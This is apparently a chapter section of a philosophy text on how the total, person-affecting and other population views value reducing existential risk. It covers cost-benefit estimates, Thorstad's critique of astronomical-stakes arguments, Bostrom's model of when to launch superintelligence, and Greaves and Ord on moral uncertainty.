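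## How strong a case for reducing existential risk each view gives

Humanity is probably a very long way from Handfield's last generation. The practical question today is how much people should give up to keep it going, and the answer depends on why its survival matters. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord offers five grounds for concern about existential risk:

- **The present.** A catastrophe could kill everyone alive.
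- **The future.** It would prevent all the good lives and achievements that might have followed.
- **The past.** It would end what earlier generations built and handed on to us.
- **Civilisational virtues.** A humanity that gambles with its survival lacks prudence and patience, which Ord thinks a whole civilisation can have, much as a person can.
- **Cosmic significance.** It might leave the universe without moral agents.

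The appeal to virtue is a criticism of how humanity behaves and doesn't establish how bad extinction would be. The ten people in CHILDLESS could decide to be the last without any recklessness. Debts to the past are modest, as Kaczmarek and Beard accept. Arguments about priorities therefore usually concern the present and the future, where people can at least try to quantify what is at stake.

### Tiny reductions in an enormous loss

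Bostrom made the best-known calculation in 2013. He took his conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives and considered a reduction in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Even this tiny change would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million people. By that standard, almost any effort that made extinction slightly less likely would do more good than curing a major disease.

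The calculation assumes something like the total view, since it counts a future life as equal to a life saved now. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that assumption and objects to the arithmetic. Bostrom's future lasts ten million centuries, and humanity has to survive them all. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that, the risk per century could be only about two in a million. Many writers who urge action put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Even a tiny increase in the chance of surviving the whole period therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in each century, and most of those centuries are beyond our influence.

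In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad develops a more general argument from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the world is then *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. With a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value, while with a risk of 0.1% it is 999. Surviving the present century is worth *v* ÷ *r*, which includes the century itself and everything we can expect afterwards. If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, our chance of surviving rises by *fr*, so the gain is

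*fr* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *fv*

The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. A greater risk gives us more to prevent now, but it also means that the future we save will probably be shorter. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain us only one century.

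The same effect shrinks the loss in the ten-person example. Suppose the 90 later people in CONTINUE come in nine generations of ten, and before each one there is a 20% chance that the line ends. Their expected welfare is then about 2,080 units instead of 5,400. That is still far more than the 400 the ten lose by dying early in KILLING. But a real future with the same continuing risk would fall short of the one Bostrom describes by a much larger factor.

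More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If the risk were 20% in every future century and we could reduce it by a tenth in each, the gain would be five-ninths of the value of a century. If the value of a century grew with the square of its distance from the present, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 49,950*v* at a risk of 0.2%, so the higher people think the risk is, the harder it is for them to show that the stakes are astronomical.

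They can answer that the danger will pass. Carl Sagan thought that humanity was in a time of perils because its technology had outgrown its wisdom, and that humanity might become fairly safe if it survived this period. The table shows how many centuries a one-tenth reduction in this century's risk would be worth in that case, assuming a risk of 20% per century while the peril lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
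|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The gain from reducing existential risk is large only if the period of high risk is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should put a lot of resources into staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

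Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such safety. Ord hopes that humanity will become more united, but for a country with 5% of the world's people, unity could increase the number of people its government looks after by at most twentyfold. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. But he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perilous period by putting a single authority in charge of the other risks. This version of the hypothesis may matter most, since Ord considers AI the largest risk this century.

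These assumptions can change practical advice. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If that risk is 2% per century, and ten billion people could otherwise live on Earth for a million years, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad adds an overall extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century. The best work in global health costs about $100 per year of life saved.

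The future may also contain fewer people than Bostrom assumes, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Like Alexandrie and Eden's models, the projection makes the bold assumption that a fertility rate will hold for many centuries. But if the projection is right, future people will outnumber people alive today by only about three to one.

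### Counting only the people alive now

Someone who gives future people no weight can ignore most of these disputes, because extinction would kill everyone alive. Gregory Lewis made an early estimate of what preventing this is worth in his 2018 essay *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. There were then 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so a sudden extinction would have cost each of them about 32.5 years:

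7.6 billion × 32.5 years = 247 billion years of life

Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He supposed that spending $1 billion in a year would lower that year's risk by a hundredth, a reduction of one in a million. In expectation, this would save 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single figures, and the cases in which the money achieves little raise the average cost. His mean estimate was about $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

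That was worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much additional spending on health care in rich countries. Lewis thought it would be suspicious if preventing extinction were also the best buy on a person-affecting view. He also noted that the result depends on which person-affecting view one holds. An Epicurean would count none of the lost years, while a presentist would value protecting people ten years from now less than protecting them today, because some of today's people will have died by then.

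Lewis's figure of 1% per century now looks low beside what many researchers think about AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reports a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones himself uses 1% over about a decade. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth

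1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. This is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. It sounds less extravagant once we remember that the payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life. Over ten to twenty years, it comes to between 6% and 12% of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

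People's willingness to pay to reduce the risk justifies spending only if the spending works. In Jones's main case, spending could remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that. If future generations are given no weight, it would then be best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. If people also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the figure would be 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

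Nobody has measured how much safety the money would buy, and this is a greater uncertainty in the argument than the value of life. Agencies infer the value of life from what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times greater, but Jones's model allows for this, since each further dollar of lost consumption reduces welfare by more than the last.

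Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case for public spending. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 17% over the next century. They describe a set of measures, including better disease surveillance and research on AI safety, that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would lower the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has three steps:

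1. The reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to them is worth $517 billion, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. The case for the measures depends on the estimate that they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the costs would exceed the benefits. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by imagining many worlds that fit our evidence and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic.

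Thornley rejects person-affecting views, as his argument about Amy and Bobby showed, but he and Shulman still think governments should base policy on cost-benefit analysis. If the absence of future generations is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in risk. A government that cut pensions and medical care for such a small reduction would soon lose voters' support. One could reply that cost-benefit analysis doesn't inspire voters either, and that the thought of being the generation that ended human history might move them more.

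Shulman and Thornley also expect ordinary cost-benefit policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures add less because they overlap with those. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Suppose also that safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

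None of these sums gives extinction extra weight. A disaster that kills five billion out of nine billion people counts for five-ninths as much as one that kills everybody, as it should on the equivalence view. The views differ most clearly on refuges, which are well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge would save few of the people alive now, so it is worth little on the equivalence view. On the total view, or if humanity has final value as Frick believes, a refuge could be one of the best uses of money. If suffering has enough weight, or lives must pass a high threshold to add value, a refuge could do harm. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. At $5 a year from each American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

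### Could existing people gain from the risk?

Concern for existing people can also justify taking enormous risks with their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would be in their interests. Without it, everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades, and Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

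His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

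(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the prospect of very long lives. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

Even someone who accepts a risk of 97% should wait if a short delay would make it much smaller. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *s* as safety research progresses. Life expectancy with a launch after *t* years is

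*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*st*)) ÷ *m*₁

The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years she then gains. The best time to launch is when the deaths from any further delay would cancel out the gain in safety. Solving for that point, the risk must have fallen to

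(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *s*)

If it is already lower, it is best to launch at once. The table applies these formulas to several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
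| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress in reducing the risk can favour launching sooner. If the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately at a 50% risk of killing everyone, because too many people would die while waiting for a modest improvement. The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left does best with a launch at a risk of 48%, and someone with sixty years left does best to wait until the risk is 13%. Bostrom infers that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

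He finds that caring less about distant years usually lengthens the wait, while expecting life to be much better afterwards shortens it. He also thinks that safety research will go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

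Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and the possible moral status of digital minds, and it assumes that somebody can choose the date. A badly designed pause might push development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Including future people could reverse the result. If humanity might last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds ten million years to its expected future, so a delay of a few centuries would be a small loss by comparison, provided nothing else destroyed us in the meantime. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

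A critic who cares only about existing people can restate the gamble as a treatment that is certain to kill 97% of the population, chosen by lot, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Before the draw, each person's life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Bostrom's simple model treats this the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone, and he notes that we can read the probability as the expected share of people who die. Yet hardly anyone would allow a treatment that kills about eight billion people so that some 250 million can live for a very long time.

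Most people would not accept these odds for themselves, which weakens the defence that a fair lottery gives everybody the same prospects and that nobody can complain about odds she would accept. Bostrom grants that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore includes a version in which extra years matter less the more of them one has, though this lengthens the waits only moderately. For anyone who considers extinction a further loss, the original gamble is worse than the treatment, because it will probably leave no survivors.

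In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader attack. Many people alive today care about future generations, so leaving those generations out also leaves out something existing people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. It would be paternalistic to override her refusal on the grounds that she has misjudged her own interests. Häggström thinks a launch should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

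He also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case while keeping a modest one to retreat to, since Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. That seems harsh, because the restriction to existing people is in the paper's subtitle. The point about consent is stronger. Surgeons ask for their patients' consent before a dangerous operation, and here everyone on Earth would bear the risk. Someone in her twenties who expects another sixty good years has a serious objection to a risk worth taking mainly for people much older, and on Scanlon's theory their gains can't be added together to outweigh hers.

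### Choosing without knowing which view is right

The total view and the Narrow Principle imply opposite choices about Glover's drug, which makes the ten existing people infertile but happier. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) examines a method for people who can't decide between such theories. It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply the value each theory assigns it by our confidence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. An improbable theory can then determine the choice if much more is at stake under it than under the others. People lock their bicycles for a similar reason, even though theft on any given day is unlikely.

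On the total view, CONTINUE is 5,300 units better than the drug. On a person-affecting view, the drug is 100 units better than CONTINUE. Someone who divides her confidence between these two views should therefore refuse the drug if she gives the total view more than about a 2% chance of being right.

Greaves and Ord give a more realistic example. Suppose humanity can expect another 10,000 centuries with seven billion people in each. Everyone alive could give up a thousandth of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000:

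- **Gain:** 10,000 × 7 billion ÷ 100,000 = 700 million lives
- **Cost:** 7 billion ÷ 1,000 = the equivalent of 7 million lives

On the total view, the net gain is 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Confidence of about 1% in the total view is therefore enough to justify the sacrifice, and the confidence required falls towards zero as the possible future population grows. The total view also outweighs the average view and variable-value views when that population is large enough, because any reasons against protecting the future on those views do not keep growing with its size.

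This result also changes if the risk stays high. At 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and the gain falls to 280,000 lives. Even the total view then counts against the sacrifice. The sacrifice is justified on the total view only if humanity can expect at least a hundred more centuries, which requires a risk of less than about 1% per century.

The method also needs a common scale for different theories. Multiplying every value on the average view by a million changes nothing within that view, but it could make the average view outweigh the total view in the combined sum. The total view and a person-affecting view can share a natural scale, because both assign the same value to giving an existing person another year of life. Someone might instead give the theories equal influence by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size for each. In the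 choice about the drug, the total view would then lose its advantage, and we would follow the more probable theory.

Even on a common scale, the total view may not determine which option is better. Dividing confidence among several critical-level views has the same effect as accepting a single one with an average threshold. If someone divides her confidence equally between thresholds of 0 and 65, her effective threshold is 32.5, and CONTINUE is still better than CHILDLESS because the later people have 60 each. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) objects that asymmetric views are unbounded as well. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, CONTINUE is 10,800 units worse than CHILDLESS, while on the total view it is 5,400 units better. Someone who divides her confidence between these two views should therefore prefer CHILDLESS if she gives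 the suffering-weighted view more than one-third.

Greaves and Ord also set aside theories on which some outcomes are incommensurate. Their result therefore doesn't cover one of the main alternatives to the total view, the neutral range as Frick and Rabinowicz understand it.

Many people will find it absurd that a theory they consider almost certainly false could settle such questions. By the same reasoning, someone with slight confidence in the total view, and none in other critical-level views, should prefer a large enough population of drab lives to any population of excellent ones. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the method for this reason. But following only one's favourite theory can also go badly wrong, because a favourite theory with a 10% chance of being right may favour an option that one is 90% sure is much worse.

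Lewis suggests that if preventing extinction is the best option on the total view and a good one on a person-affecting view, doubt about which view is right is no reason to dismiss it. This argument supports disease surveillance, which protects people alive now whether or not anyone comes after them. It is less useful for judging refuges or the launch of superintelligence, where what is best for existing people may be very different from what is best for humanity's survival.
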